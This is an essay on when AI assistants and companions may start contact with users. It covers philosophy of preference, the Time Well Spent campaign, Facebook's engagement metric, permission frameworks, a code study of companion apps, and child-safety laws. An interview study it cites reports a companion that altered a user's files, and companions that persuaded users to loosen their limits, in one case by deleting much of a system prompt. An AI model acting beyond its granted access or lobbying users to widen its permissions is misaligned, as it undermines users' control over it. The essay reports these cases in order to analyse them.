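
Frankfurt's account seems to explain why an assistant should favour Ruth's wish to ignore her phone over her wish to check it. She identifies with the first desire because she has a second-order volition in its favour. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why that volition should have any special authority, since it is only another desire. Adding it to the conflict gives Ruth more desires to choose between without showing which of them is truly her own.

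Appealing to a still higher desire doesn't help. Ruth might be tired of policing her phone habits and want to be rid of the wish to police them. An assistant that always obeyed her highest desire would then send the messages, but she could come to reject that desire too. Frankfurt recognized in 1971 that this series could go on forever, and held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one desire, which leaves no further question to ask. Watson found this arbitrary, because if a decisive commitment is what ends the series, the desire's level doesn't matter, and a person could commit to a course of action directly.

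Frankfurt returned to the problem in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), which *Desires and Beliefs* (Smith and Sayre-McCord, 2014) cites as a further development of his idea. He compared the commitment with checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the answer, then check the check, and never finish. But stopping is not arbitrary once they are confident that more checking would give the same result. Likewise, a commitment is decisive when a person makes it without reservation, believing that further careful thought would not change their mind.

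Judging by what users endorse on reflection is an improvement for anyone designing an assistant, because it gives weight to a view the user has settled on and little to an irritated "I should really stop this" at midnight. But checking a sum works because the column has a correct total, and comparing reflection to it doesn't show that there is a correct answer about Ruth's evenings for further thought to find.

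Watson's account replaces higher-order desires with values. To value something is to judge it worthwhile, and a person's values are the aims and principles they would put forward, when calm and honest with themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. People can want things they don't value. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. So Watson agrees with Frankfurt that people sometimes act on desires they reject, and disagrees only about the explanation.

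Watson's version also suits contact policies better. He points out that people deciding what to do usually ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, rather than which of their desires they want to act on. Ruth doesn't need a theory of her own motives to decide that a weekly summary is better than a nightly message. Neither account deals well with a considered view that someone else has instilled, and Watson conceded this about his own in 1982. That matters if an assistant's messages help shape the opinion its user later judges them by.

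### Preferences that depend on the hour

Infante and colleagues argue that nobody has shown that people have consistent preferences beneath their choices to reconstruct. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap doesn't show which figure is a mistake, or whether either is, even though owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much.

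In one study, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Someone who sets a contact policy on a quiet Sunday morning may similarly underrate how much they will want company on Tuesday night, so even a reflective answer may not be their true preference.

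Better reasoning may not settle what a person prefers. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner may be too, because the cake's position could affect what he feels like eating without causing any error in his reasoning. Thoma (2020) calls the critique powerful.

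The critique is strongest against a company that claims to know what its users would want if they were perfectly rational. There is no fact to check that claim against, so the company can attribute to users whatever preferences suit it. The critique is weaker against relying on a user's actual judgement of a policy, which someone can find out by asking, though that judgement may depend on when and how they ask. Infante and colleagues cite research showing that people give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about when they judge how satisfied they are with their lives. A survey about notifications may likewise make notifications seem more important than they are.

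One reply draws on the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that a preference is a judgement based on everything the person thinks relevant. Judgements can be mistaken in a way that mere feelings cannot. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *On the Econ within* that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends corrected preferences by appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the implausible assumption that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside the person, but Ruth could make her attitudes fit together by keeping either her Sunday view or her Tuesday one.

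A more modest reply, that an assistant doesn't need a complete set of true preferences, seems stronger. Infante and colleagues describe a proposal by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel to rely only on preferences that stay the same when irrelevant circumstances change. Suppose that on Sunday morning Ruth ranks a weekly summary first, no messages second and nightly messages last. On Tuesday night she ranks nightly messages first, the weekly summary second and no messages last. Both times she prefers the weekly summary to no messages, so the assistant can rely on that preference. The rule gives no guidance on whether to send nightly messages or the weekly summary, because her answers conflict.

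Bernheim and Rangel suggest reducing such gaps by discarding choices that people make when they cannot properly attend to or process information. That would be fair if Ruth was half asleep when she answered on Tuesday. If she was wide awake and lonely, her reasoning may have been sound, and discarding her answer would only favour what she prefers on Sundays. Sen's metaranking would let Ruth choose between the two preferences herself, though she might not choose the same way on both days. A maker could start with the weekly summary, which is nobody's worst option, and let her ask for more.

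### Ideals that people do not live by

People also approve of rules they don't really want to live under. Suppose a user agrees in January that his assistant should message him at six every morning to remind him to run. In February he dismisses 25 of the 28 reminders and stays in bed. When asked at lunchtime, he says the rule is a good one and should stay. If the assistant follows his endorsement, it will keep waking him up, so reflective endorsement doesn't always mean fewer messages. The revealed-preference view looks more sensible in this case.

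Frankfurt's distinction between second-order desires and second-order volitions helps with this case. He describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand them. The doctor doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug, and may even arrange things so that he can't. The would-be runner may similarly want to be the sort of person who longs to run at six, without wanting that longing to get him out of bed. If so, an assistant that treats his wish as an instruction has misunderstood it.

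Watson argues that if a supposed value never inclined someone to act, even in the right circumstances, that would count against its being their value. He also distinguishes values from attitudes that people have merely absorbed. Someone brought up to think divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage while seeing no good reason to stay in it. "I should look at my phone less" may often be an attitude of this kind, which people repeat because they have heard it so often.

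So a defender of reflective endorsement still has to consider what people do, though some behaviour is better evidence of what they endorse. Ruth's failure to mute the assistant is weak evidence, because muting it would also block the messages she values. Her attempts to keep the phone in a drawer are stronger evidence, because they take some effort and she would have no reason to make them unless she meant what she says. The runner got up three times in February, which is weak evidence that he values running and somewhat stronger evidence that six o'clock is too early for him.

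Endorsement can also rest on a factual mistake. In *Wanting to Want*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor suggests that an addict would probably be much less upset about wanting heroin if it didn't harm her health or her ambitions. Similarly, a user may wish she didn't want an evening message only because she thinks it ruins her sleep. She might drop that wish if she learned that she sleeps perfectly well. The standard therefore requires informed approval, but a company could use that requirement to dismiss a complaint by deciding that the user is misinformed. A safer course is to give her the information and accept her decision.

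Sen's metarankings suggest a compromise for the runner. He may rank a life with early runs above one with lunchtime walks, and both above a life with neither. Since he won't run early, the assistant can offer to help him walk at lunchtime. A reminder at noon would probably serve his values better than another at six, when he is still asleep.

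## The Time Well Spent critique of notifications

The idea that software should do what its users approve of on reflection reached the public largely through a campaign about phones. Tristan Harris, then at Google, started it in 2013 with a slide deck for his colleagues, which a website later published as *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing (deck and transcript)* (2018). The deck complains that products exploit human weaknesses until people act against their "better judgment". It contains no philosophy, but the people it describes resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

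### From a slide deck to a campaign

According to a Deutsche Telekom biography, Harris was a magician as a child and studied persuasive technology at Stanford. Google had bought his company. In his deck, he told colleagues that Google set the notification standards on more than half the world's mobile phones and shaped over 11 billion interruptions a day. He thought startups were too small to change this. More than 1,500 employees joined an internal group to work on it.

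In 2016 Harris left to run a nonprofit called Time Well Spent. Newton (2018) reports in *'Time well spent' is shaping up to be tech's next big debate* that Joe Edelman says he and Harris coined the phrase together. By 2018 Harris was leading the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit with the same aims. Common Sense Media announced in *Common Sense Partners with the Center for Humane Technology* that the center had joined a campaign to make technology less intrusive and less addictive.

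### The argument

Harris's deck and his 2016 essay, *How Technology is Hijacking Your Mind*, contain an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies that earn more when people use their products for longer compete for a limited supply of attention.
2. Notifications are the cheapest way to win that attention, since they cost almost nothing to send and people respond to interruptions quickly.
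3. People regret much of the use that follows.
4. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of a product's value to its users, and companies should measure whether people are glad of the time.

The essay argues that well-meaning designers keep using these tricks because a company that gives up an effective one loses users to rivals that keep it. It calls the result a tragedy of the commons, in which each sender gains from interrupting people and everyone's concentration suffers.

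The deck attributes the regret to several weaknesses, and bad forecasting is the one most relevant to notifications. Its example is an alert telling a user that a friend has tagged her in a photo. She seems to be choosing whether to see the photo, but she may really be choosing whether to spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook. Suppose she would give up five minutes of her evening for the photo and expects to spend one. If she opens the alert and stays for 20 minutes, she ends up 15 minutes worse off. A company that measures time spent will count this as a better result than if she had left after one minute.

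This user misjudges the downside of opening the alert, unlike someone who opens a message because the buzz has already disturbed them. Choices based on a wrong forecast are weak evidence of people's preferences.

The essay also compares phones to slot machines, which hold people's interest by paying out unpredictably. An assistant that sends four good messages in 20, with no pattern to them, rewards its user in much the same way, even if nobody planned it. Harris says nobody planned this effect in email, since no one profits when millions of people check an empty inbox.

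His argument about the fear of missing something is less convincing. He argues that people stay subscribed because there is always perhaps a 1% chance of missing something important, and that the fear fades once they unplug because "we don't miss what we don't see". That may be true of a friend's holiday photos, but a person who never sees a fraud warning can still lose money.

### What the campaign proposed for notifications

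In the 2013 deck, Harris asked Google to send fewer interruptions, hold back unimportant notifications, and collect notifications into digests by default. In the essay, he added that people should be able to set times for checking their apps and receive new messages at those times, and that phones should help users foresee the consequences of a click. Because of the competition problem, he called for shared design standards and suggested that an industry consortium or a public regulator monitor abuses. Fortune (2018) reported that by March 2018 he was asking how to get Apple to build a phone that interrupts people less by default.

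The morning briefs from ChatGPT Pulse and Claude Duet are close to the digest he had in mind. A digest makes the reward more predictable and interrupts once, but it doesn't help the café owner whose job candidate has an offer expiring at six that evening. Cases like hers depend on the exception for important messages, and the deck doesn't define "important".

CNN (2020) relayed the Center's blunter rule for users, which was to turn off every notification except those that come directly from people, such as texts and calls. Common Sense Media's *Control Your Phone, Don't Let It Control You* explains that most notifications come from machines and are meant to draw people into apps they might not otherwise open. The rule needs no data about the user, and nobody has to decide what counts as important. But applied to an assistant, it would block everything, including the reminder about the forgotten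 invoice.

The rule also depends on people being able to tell a person's message from a machine's. But Harris himself points out in his essay that when a friend tags you in a photo, the friend may only be accepting Facebook's suggestion. The two are even harder to tell apart when an AI companion texts to ask how the interview went, because a machine has written something that people normally hear from friends.

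Harris also had a replacement for time spent as a measure. His favourite example was Couchsurfing, a site that matches travellers with people who offer them a free couch. As he explains in WNYC's *What Is Our Attention Actually Worth?*, the site asked host and guest how positive their hours together had been, then subtracted the time both had spent on the website. If they had 20 good hours together after six hours of searching and messaging, the site would credit itself with 14. The aim was to count only good hours that would not have happened without the site.

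An assistant could keep a similar account by estimating the trouble its messages saved people and subtracting the time they spent reading them. This would count the user's attention against a message, which open rates and time spent never do. The maker would still have to work out what the user would have done without the message, since the tester, for example, might have remembered the invoice the next day.

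### Facebook adopts the phrase

On 11 January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook would help make sure that time on it was "time well spent". Newton says the company had co-opted the slogan. Zuckerberg used it to mean that research showed people valued their time on Facebook and felt better afterwards. Harris wanted companies to look at what they contributed to users' lives instead of counting comments and shares.

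Facebook went on counting comments and shares. Mosseri (2018) announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook, would favour posts likely to start conversations between friends. The company would predict which posts a user might want to discuss, share or react to, and rank those higher.

Leaked documents later showed how Facebook measured this. According to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company devised a score called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in just over a month at the end of 2017. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments. It used the results to predict how many more posts people would write, so the score partly reflected what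 kept them posting.

In the first version, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a comment of at least about five different words earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If likes from friends count in full, a post that 40 friends like scores 40, while a post with ten angry comments from strangers scores 10 × 30 × 0.3, or 90.

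Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected time spent to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but an internal note quoted by Metz lists time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) points out that time spent had already fallen in 2017, before the change.

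When Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. Publishers and political parties had learned which posts scored well under the new algorithm. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the algorithm. The change partly worked as Facebook had hoped, since people found posts from close connections more meaningful and those posts were more trustworthy. But staff concluded that the harm from the weight on comments and reshares was greater than this benefit.

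Facebook's spokesman replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, many of which are older than the company. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any such system. Both points are fair, and Facebook did make corrections, such as cutting the value of an "angry" reaction from five points to zero by late 2020.

The documents are more damaging about how the company decided what to fix. In April 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who presented the idea, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for users' well-being, and was now treating it as a reason to reject a change meant to improve their feed.

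### How a measure of approval becomes a measure of activity

An assistant's maker could repeat this without any bad intent. Asking users what they endorse is slow, so the maker asks once and looks for a behaviour that goes with approval. Suppose users write long replies to 30 of 100 messages, and later say that 24 of those 30 messages were worth having. The maker then starts counting long replies instead of asking again. The assistant learns to end every message with a question, and long replies double to 60. By the old ratio, users should endorse 48 of those 60 messages, but adding a question has not made any of them more useful.

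Facebook's experience is imperfect evidence for this. MSI did not directly measure endorsement, because the original survey asked about feedback from other people, not whether users approved of their feeds. MSI also changed a feed, where publishers and parties could compete for points. An assistant writes its own messages, so the pressure to earn points would come from its training.

Asking people can still be useful, as the 2018 surveys revealed the problem within months. Facebook's mistake was to give the score priority over the surveys. A developer that wants to follow its users' considered judgement has to keep asking them and be willing to drop a change that raises replies while approval falls.

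Meta has since returned to surveys for Reels, its short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* describes a system that learns from what people say interests them, and reports that likes, shares and follow rates improved. Those gains may well mean that people got videos they were happier with. But if Meta uses likes and follows to decide whether to keep the system, it is still judging the system by engagement.

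### Regret, taste and advertising

Critics can point out that the campaign's evidence of regret was thin. Its best-known figures came from Moment, an app that tracks screen time and helps people limit it. According to the Internet Health Report, Moment asked thousands of its users a yes-or-no question about their apps: "Are you happy with your time spent?" Users who said they were happy with their time on Facebook spent 18 minutes a day on it, while those who said they were unhappy spent 47. People who install such an app are more likely than most to worry about their phone use. The comparison also can't show that the extra half-hour made anyone unhappy, since a person who is already miserable may scroll for longer.

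The question wasn't about notifications either. Telegram, a messaging app, was among the four apps that left people least happy. That fits poorly with a rule that exempts messages sent by people, although Telegram also carries broadcast channels.

People may also report regret because they have heard they ought to feel it. Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021) warns that answers about problematic use may reflect cultural norms and media stories about social media. Meta has an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning is sound. Harris's talks were among those stories, and someone who has just heard a phone compared to a slot machine may well judge last night's browsing more harshly. Changing people's notifications in an experiment and then asking how they feel can test the claim better than a survey of regret.

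Another complaint is that the campaign presents only one picture of a good life. Harris's deck contrasts the inbox with travel in a remote country and an hour of dancing. His essay describes friends staring at a list of bars while a band plays in the park across the street. A housebound person whose evenings depend on a phone might choose different examples. Harris objects in the deck that a few designers, mostly young white men in San Francisco, decide how millions spend their attention, and a critic could make much the same objection to the campaign.

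Its defenders reasonably answer that the essay refers to what would be time well spent "for you". Edelman likewise told designers to start from their users' actual values. By that standard, an assistant should keep writing every night to someone who, on reflection, wants the company. The complaint applies more strongly to fixed advice, such as silencing everything a machine sends.

The measures companies adopted have a similar problem. In 2018, Apple, Google and Facebook all released tools that show people how long they spend on their phones or in an app, but time spent is the measure the campaign wanted to replace. *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being* (2022) argues that recent measures of digital well-being, which track time and connection, are still forms of user engagement. A falling total may be good news, but it doesn't show whether someone gave up an hour with a lonely friend or an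 hour of arguing with strangers.

Critics also say the campaign blames design for problems that business models cause. The criticism is understandable, since most of the campaign's early proposals are changes to how products look and behave. But Harris had described the competitive pressure in 2013, and in Stanford eCorner's *An Arms Race for Your Attention* (2017) he advised people to judge a company's goals by what it is beholden to. In Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* (2018), he names advertising as the underlying problem and addictive design as one of its results.

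That diagnosis applies only partly to assistants. A company that sells subscriptions has less reason to want long sessions than one that sells advertising space, but it still needs people to renew, and a daily message reminds them that they have the assistant. Removing advertisements would therefore weaken the incentive to send pointless messages but not eliminate it.

Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, agree with the campaign that engagement is a bad measure of what people want. But they doubt its remedy, because people's preferences change with context and over time, which makes "true preferences" hard to define as well. Through a conversation between designers at an invented company who are looking for a better metric, they argue that finding one is much harder than criticising clicks.

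Lyngs and colleagues argue that counting clicks or minutes is clearly worse than some alternatives, even if nobody can say which alternative is best. They think one promising option is to let users choose between the algorithms that select what they see. An assistant could similarly let its user choose between a daily digest, urgent messages only, or a message whenever it finds something relevant. Ruth's choice might still depend on the day, but it would be on record, and her assistant's maker would find it harder to reinterpret that choice than to adjust a score.

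## The case for letting the user's explicit permission decide

On the third view of AI-initiated contact, a user's recorded choice is an instruction, rather than evidence of what they want for the maker to weigh alongside open rates and survey answers, so an assistant should write first only within the permission its user has given and not withdrawn.

The argument for this view is mostly about authority. A neighbour with your spare key may be right that you would love to come home to a clean kitchen, but they still need your permission to go in and clean it. Likewise, an assistant might correctly predict that Ruth would welcome a message at ten at night, but defenders of permission deny that an accurate prediction gives it any right to interrupt her.

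Users can also tell more easily when an assistant has violated an explicit permission. Ruth cannot see how an assistant estimated the probability that she wants a message, or check its maker's theory of what she would think on reflection. But if she has not allowed messages after nine and one arrives at a quarter past ten, she knows at once that something has gone wrong.

Permission comes before Horvitz's calculation but doesn't replace it. If Ruth has allowed messages about bills, the assistant still has to decide whether a £2 increase is worth mentioning, and for that it needs either her revealed or her reflectively endorsed preferences. Permission reduces the number of cases in which the assistant has to use one of these standards, but it doesn't settle which one is right.

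### What a standing permission contains

A usable permission must specify what the assistant may write about, when, how often, and how the user can stop the messages. For example, a user might allow messages about bills and appointments between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m., at most two a day, with fraud warnings at any hour.

*Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes software that could enforce terms like these while planning messages ahead. But a planned message can become outdated before it is sent. Suppose a user mentions an interview tomorrow, and the AI schedules a good-luck message for the morning. If the employer then cancels the interview, an ordinary timer will still send the message.

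Yang's system can store a drafted message to send in the near future, or just a time for the model to reassess the situation. When either falls due, the model has to confirm, change or cancel it in light of everything the user has written since, so the scheduled time alone is never enough to authorise a message.

The language model only proposes a plan, and ordinary code controls delivery. If the plan leaves a due message unresolved, or the user writes something new while the model is still working, the code rejects the whole plan and sends nothing. When no user message is waiting for an answer, the code also checks allow(t), which is true if the AI may start contact at time t. Under Ruth's terms, allow(t) would be true only between nine and seven, and only if the assistant had sent fewer than two messages that day. Yang leaves the details to an outside policy, but allow(t) takes only the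 time as input, so Ruth's exception for fraud warnings would need a second input for the kind of message.

Yang also requires that users can inspect planned messages and the reasons for them, and can cancel contact the system has already arranged. Otherwise someone who withdraws permission on Monday might still get a message on Tuesday that the system scheduled on Sunday.

A user of this framework can also require the AI to write, by limiting how long it may stay silent. Once the limit has passed and allow(t) is true, the code rejects any plan that contains no message. Suppose the limit is three days, quiet hours run from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m., and the AI last wrote at 11 p.m. on Monday, in reply to the user. The limit passes at 11 p.m. on Thursday, during quiet hours, so the AI has to write at 8 a.m. on Friday, even if it has nothing to report. A housebound person might want this, but they have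 authorised the message before anyone knows whether it will be worth reading.

Yang built a prototype and illustrated it with an invented conversation but did not run a user study. The prototype shows that software can enforce such terms, but not that people would set them well.

### How twelve companions and assistants handle contact

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines how existing systems decide to write to the user and what they do when the user says no. It covers twelve open-source projects, chosen from 93 eligible ones because they differed in useful ways: four companions, four assistants, one that served both purposes, and three components that add memory or timed wake-ups to other systems. The paper separates instructions that a model is supposed to follow from checks that the program itself carries out. The researchers read the code and prompts but did not run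 the systems, so the findings describe how the systems were designed, not how reliably a model follows its prompts.

The assistants required messages to be useful. Sentient uses a model to judge whether a suggestion is worth sending, given its timing, the user's priorities and earlier suggestions. GAIA's instructions come closest to the permission view because they let it act unprompted on explicit reminders and tasks it is tracking, but not on plans the user merely mentioned.

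Companion apps could message users without having a task to do. One such app, Miru, may send a casual hello when its user has been quiet for a long time or hasn't answered its last message, and its prompt describes a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. Many people would see not answering as a mild refusal, and the follow-up messages Meta tested in 2025 stopped after one went unanswered. Feng and colleagues point out that a user can dismiss a bad reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message was never meant to help. Declining it may feel like rejecting a person.

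The systems also differ in what they do while the user is away. A companion called pulse wakes its model on a timer and lets it choose whether to explore, create something, write to the user or rest. Even if the model rests, the program saves a short note about the interval, which the model reads at later wake-ups and might mention to the user. Sentient uses idle time to merge duplicate records and resolve contradictions in what it has stored about the user. A permission that covers only messages does not govern this background activity, though the activity can supply reasons for later messages.

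How reliably a system stays quiet depends on whether code or a prompt enforces the silence. Sentient's code holds back notifications during quiet hours. Miru's model can propose a message, but the program checks conditions such as the user's recent activity before delivering it. In one important case, GAIA relies only on its prompt, which tells the model to stop without notifying the user if a background task starts by mistake.

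dylan-heartbeat, an add-on that wakes a companion after a period of silence, sends by default. To stay quiet, its model has to output a specific marker, and the program normally pushes any other text to the user's phone without review. Suppose the model wakes eight times a day, should stay silent every time, and garbles the marker in 2% of cases. The user will get about five accidental messages a month (8 × 30 × 0.02 = 4.8). If the program instead required a marker for sending, the same error rate would cost the user 2% of the messages the model meant to send.

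But strict quiet hours enforced in code will hold back a fraud warning unless a developer thought to exempt it. A model following a prompt can recognise an emergency that nobody foresaw. So it seems sensible to put the user's limits and named exceptions in code and let the model judge within them, which is roughly how Yang divides the work.

Refusals had very different effects in the four systems below, as Feng and colleagues describe them.

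| System | What follows a refusal | What makes it hold |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next invitation to a mini-game comes after a longer wait | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions come less often, with longer waits between them | Code, once a model has judged that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA (assistant) | The model should not repeat the offer | A prompt |
| Miru (companion) | The user's response enters a record of the relationship | Whatever the model later makes of the record |

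None of these is quite a withdrawal of permission. N.E.K.O only waits longer after a "no", as if the user had said "not now". Leon's model could read "maybe later" as more or less of a refusal than the user meant. The researchers found no code in Miru that shows users the record, so declining a chat may affect how the companion treats them for months without their knowing it. A defender of revealed preference might still favour Leon's method, because people sometimes welcome something they turned down a month earlier. On the permission view, the user should be the one to reopen the question. Feng and colleagues recommend that developers store refusals as configured rules and send nothing unless the model positively decides to. If users can also see those rules, they can delete one when they change their minds.

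The researchers could inspect only published code, so commercial products may behave better or worse. OpenAI, for example, lets users set custom rules for a dot, but a user can't tell from a conversation whether code enforces those rules or the model is only following instructions. The researchers also picked the twelve projects for variety, so the study doesn't show how common each design is.

### When the AI argues for more permission

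The same researchers interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions, nine of whom described the AI as a romantic partner. These users controlled the settings themselves, as the permission view recommends, but their control was often informal, and they tended to set firm limits after something had gone wrong. One participant restricted her companion to read-only access after it had altered files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. Another relied on an understanding that the companion would consult her, which works only as long as the model complies.

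Some participants also gave weight to what the AI said about its own limits. One participant's companion described her system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour, as too controlling, and she deleted much of it at what she called the companion's "strong suggestion". Another did not want a camera pointed at her but might consider one placed elsewhere if her companion pressed for it. Neither step is harmful in itself, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, but a permission protects a user less if the system it restricts can persuade them to loosen it. The interviews show that this can happen, but they can't establish how often, because the participants came from a single social media platform and the researchers did not verify their accounts.

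The participants experienced the companion as making choices of its own, and their understanding of the timers and prompts they had set up didn't seem to prevent this. They would have learned nothing new from a label saying that they were talking to software.

### Sunday's no and Tuesday's yes

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant on Sunday not to message her in the evenings. At 10:30 on Tuesday night, tired and a little lonely, she types "yes, message me". Both instructions are explicit, so the permission view needs a rule for which one counts.

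The simplest rule is to follow the latest instruction. It respects the user's right to change their mind, but it prevents them from making an advance commitment that binds their later self. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens safely, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. An assistant following this rule would untie him as soon as he asked. Gamblers make a similar commitment when they bar themselves from betting sites for a fixed period that they can't cut short.

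If Ruth says no to evening messages on Sunday and yes on Tuesday night, the Sunday instruction should override the Tuesday one only if she meant it as a commitment. "No evening messages" is an ordinary setting that she can change whenever she likes. Adding "and don't let me change this at night" makes it a commitment, because she has already considered the moment when she will want to undo it. It takes priority because it was an instruction about nights like Tuesday, while on Tuesday she said only what she wanted that night. This argument doesn't assume that Ruth is wiser or more truly herself on Sundays.

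People do change their minds for good reasons, so the assistant could accept Tuesday's request and apply it from nine the next morning unless she cancels it. If her view really has changed, she loses one evening of messages. If she is lonely that evening, she can still open the app and talk to the assistant, because Sunday's rule covers only contact that the assistant starts. Yang's framework also lets the AI keep answering while the contact it starts is paused.

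Permission is also stronger when Ruth offers it unprompted than when she gives it after the assistant asks, late at night, whether it should check on her later. An assistant should not ask for wider permission during hours when the user has told it not to message her, even if she is talking to it then.

A user should be able to cancel a commitment to receive messages immediately, even though permission to send them may sometimes have to wait before it takes effect. On Tuesday Ruth might say, "Write to me every evening, even if I tell you on Sunday to stop." If the assistant obeyed, it would keep sending messages she had explicitly refused. She can end an unwanted silence by writing, but she can't undo an interruption. In Yang's framework, the duty to write likewise ends as soon as the user switches it off.

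This rule is uncomfortable to apply to someone who shuts people out when depressed and who, while well, asks the assistant to keep writing if that happens. Psychiatric patients sometimes make advance agreements about their treatment, called Ulysses contracts, for similar reasons. The assistant could reasonably keep writing through weeks of silence, because the person asked it to. But if they write "leave me alone", it has to stop, which may be what they were afraid of. Permission to alert a named friend at that point would probably help them more than further messages from the assistant.

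### Can people give useful permission in advance?

Critics point out that most people keep whatever settings they are given. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users would benefit from an assistant's unrequested messages and 400 would be worse off, and only one in ten people with the wrong setting ever changes it. If messages are off by default, 60 people benefit and 540 miss out. If messages are on by default, 600 people benefit and 360 are worse off. If each person who benefits gains 3 points and each person who is worse off loses 1, the net benefit is 180 points with messages off by default and 1,440 with them on.

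Defenders of permission can reply that the 360 never agreed to anything, and that gains for other people don't make up for this. They should then admit that they are accepting a large loss of usefulness for the sake of a principle. Making every new user choose, with no option preselected, would partly solve the problem. Many will choose without thinking, but they will at least know that the setting exists.

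Users also can't easily ask in advance for something they haven't thought of, and much of an assistant's value lies in useful things nobody requested. The tester whose dot prepared a forgotten invoice could hardly have asked to be reminded of it. But he could have given permission by consequence instead of by topic, such as "tell me about anything that will cost me more than $50 if I ignore it this week". That would cover the invoice and many other problems he hadn't foreseen, but not an article he might enjoy. The assistant could put the article in a list he can open when he likes, without sending a notification.

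Some of the things people value most would fail even that kind of test. One woman in Feng and colleagues' study had mentioned in passing that she regretted never attending a particular school. After a scheduled wake-up, her AI companion looked up the school's website, and she was deeply moved. GAIA's rule against acting on things the user merely mentioned would probably have prevented the search. She had set up the wake-ups and let the model choose what to do, so the search was permitted, but only under a very broad permission. Broad permissions allow such surprises, but they also leave most decisions to the system, which must then rely on the user's clicks or guess what the user would endorse on reflection.

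Narrow permissions have the opposite problem, because there are too many to ask about. Ten kinds of message, three times of day and two channels make 60 separate choices. An assistant that asked about them one by one would be a nuisance, and people who face many such requests tend to approve them just to make them go away. In the interviews, even people keen enough to build their own companions often set firm limits only after a failure, so most users of a commercial assistant will probably set very few. A more realistic design starts with a handful of permissions and puts a button on each message that stops others of its kind. The user has to receive one unwanted message of each kind, but they can see what they are refusing.

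### Laws on night-time alerts and prompts to return

Permission also requires someone able to give it, and recent American state laws restrict contact mainly when the user is a child. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, would stop social media platforms from notifying minors between midnight and 6 a.m. and during school hours unless a parent agrees. A federal judge blocked this provision on 31 December 2024, the day before the law was due to take effect, according to California Insider's *Federal Court Partially Blocks California Law Tackling Minors’ Social Media Addiction*. The state did not appeal that part of the decision, so the limit on notifications stayed blocked when the Ninth Circuit let most of the law go ahead in September 2025 (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*).

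New York's SAFE for Kids Act sets a similar limit, due to take effect on 25 January 2027. Platforms covered by the law will need a parent's permission to send minors notifications about their personalised feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026) explains that the law covers platforms where such feeds take up at least 20% of users' time. The trade group NetChoice, which also brought the California case, sued on 23 November 2026 to stop the New York law from taking effect, as *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports.

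Both laws let a parent's permission decide, but they define the feeds they cover as ones showing media that users share or create. A companion app with no such feed could probably text a fourteen-year-old at two in the morning without a parent's permission and not break either law.

California regulates AI companions separately, under SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that an operator who knows a user is a minor must recommend a break every three hours. This requirement applies during a conversation and doesn't limit when the companion may start the next one.

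Washington's HB 2225 restricts messages that prompt users to return. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, or aims its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures against techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship. The House's version, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026), listed "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" as one of these techniques. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists such prompts among the techniques that the enacted law covers. Oregon's companion chatbot law, SB 1546, also restricts manipulative engagement techniques, according to Morgan Lewis. Both laws passed in March 2026 and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

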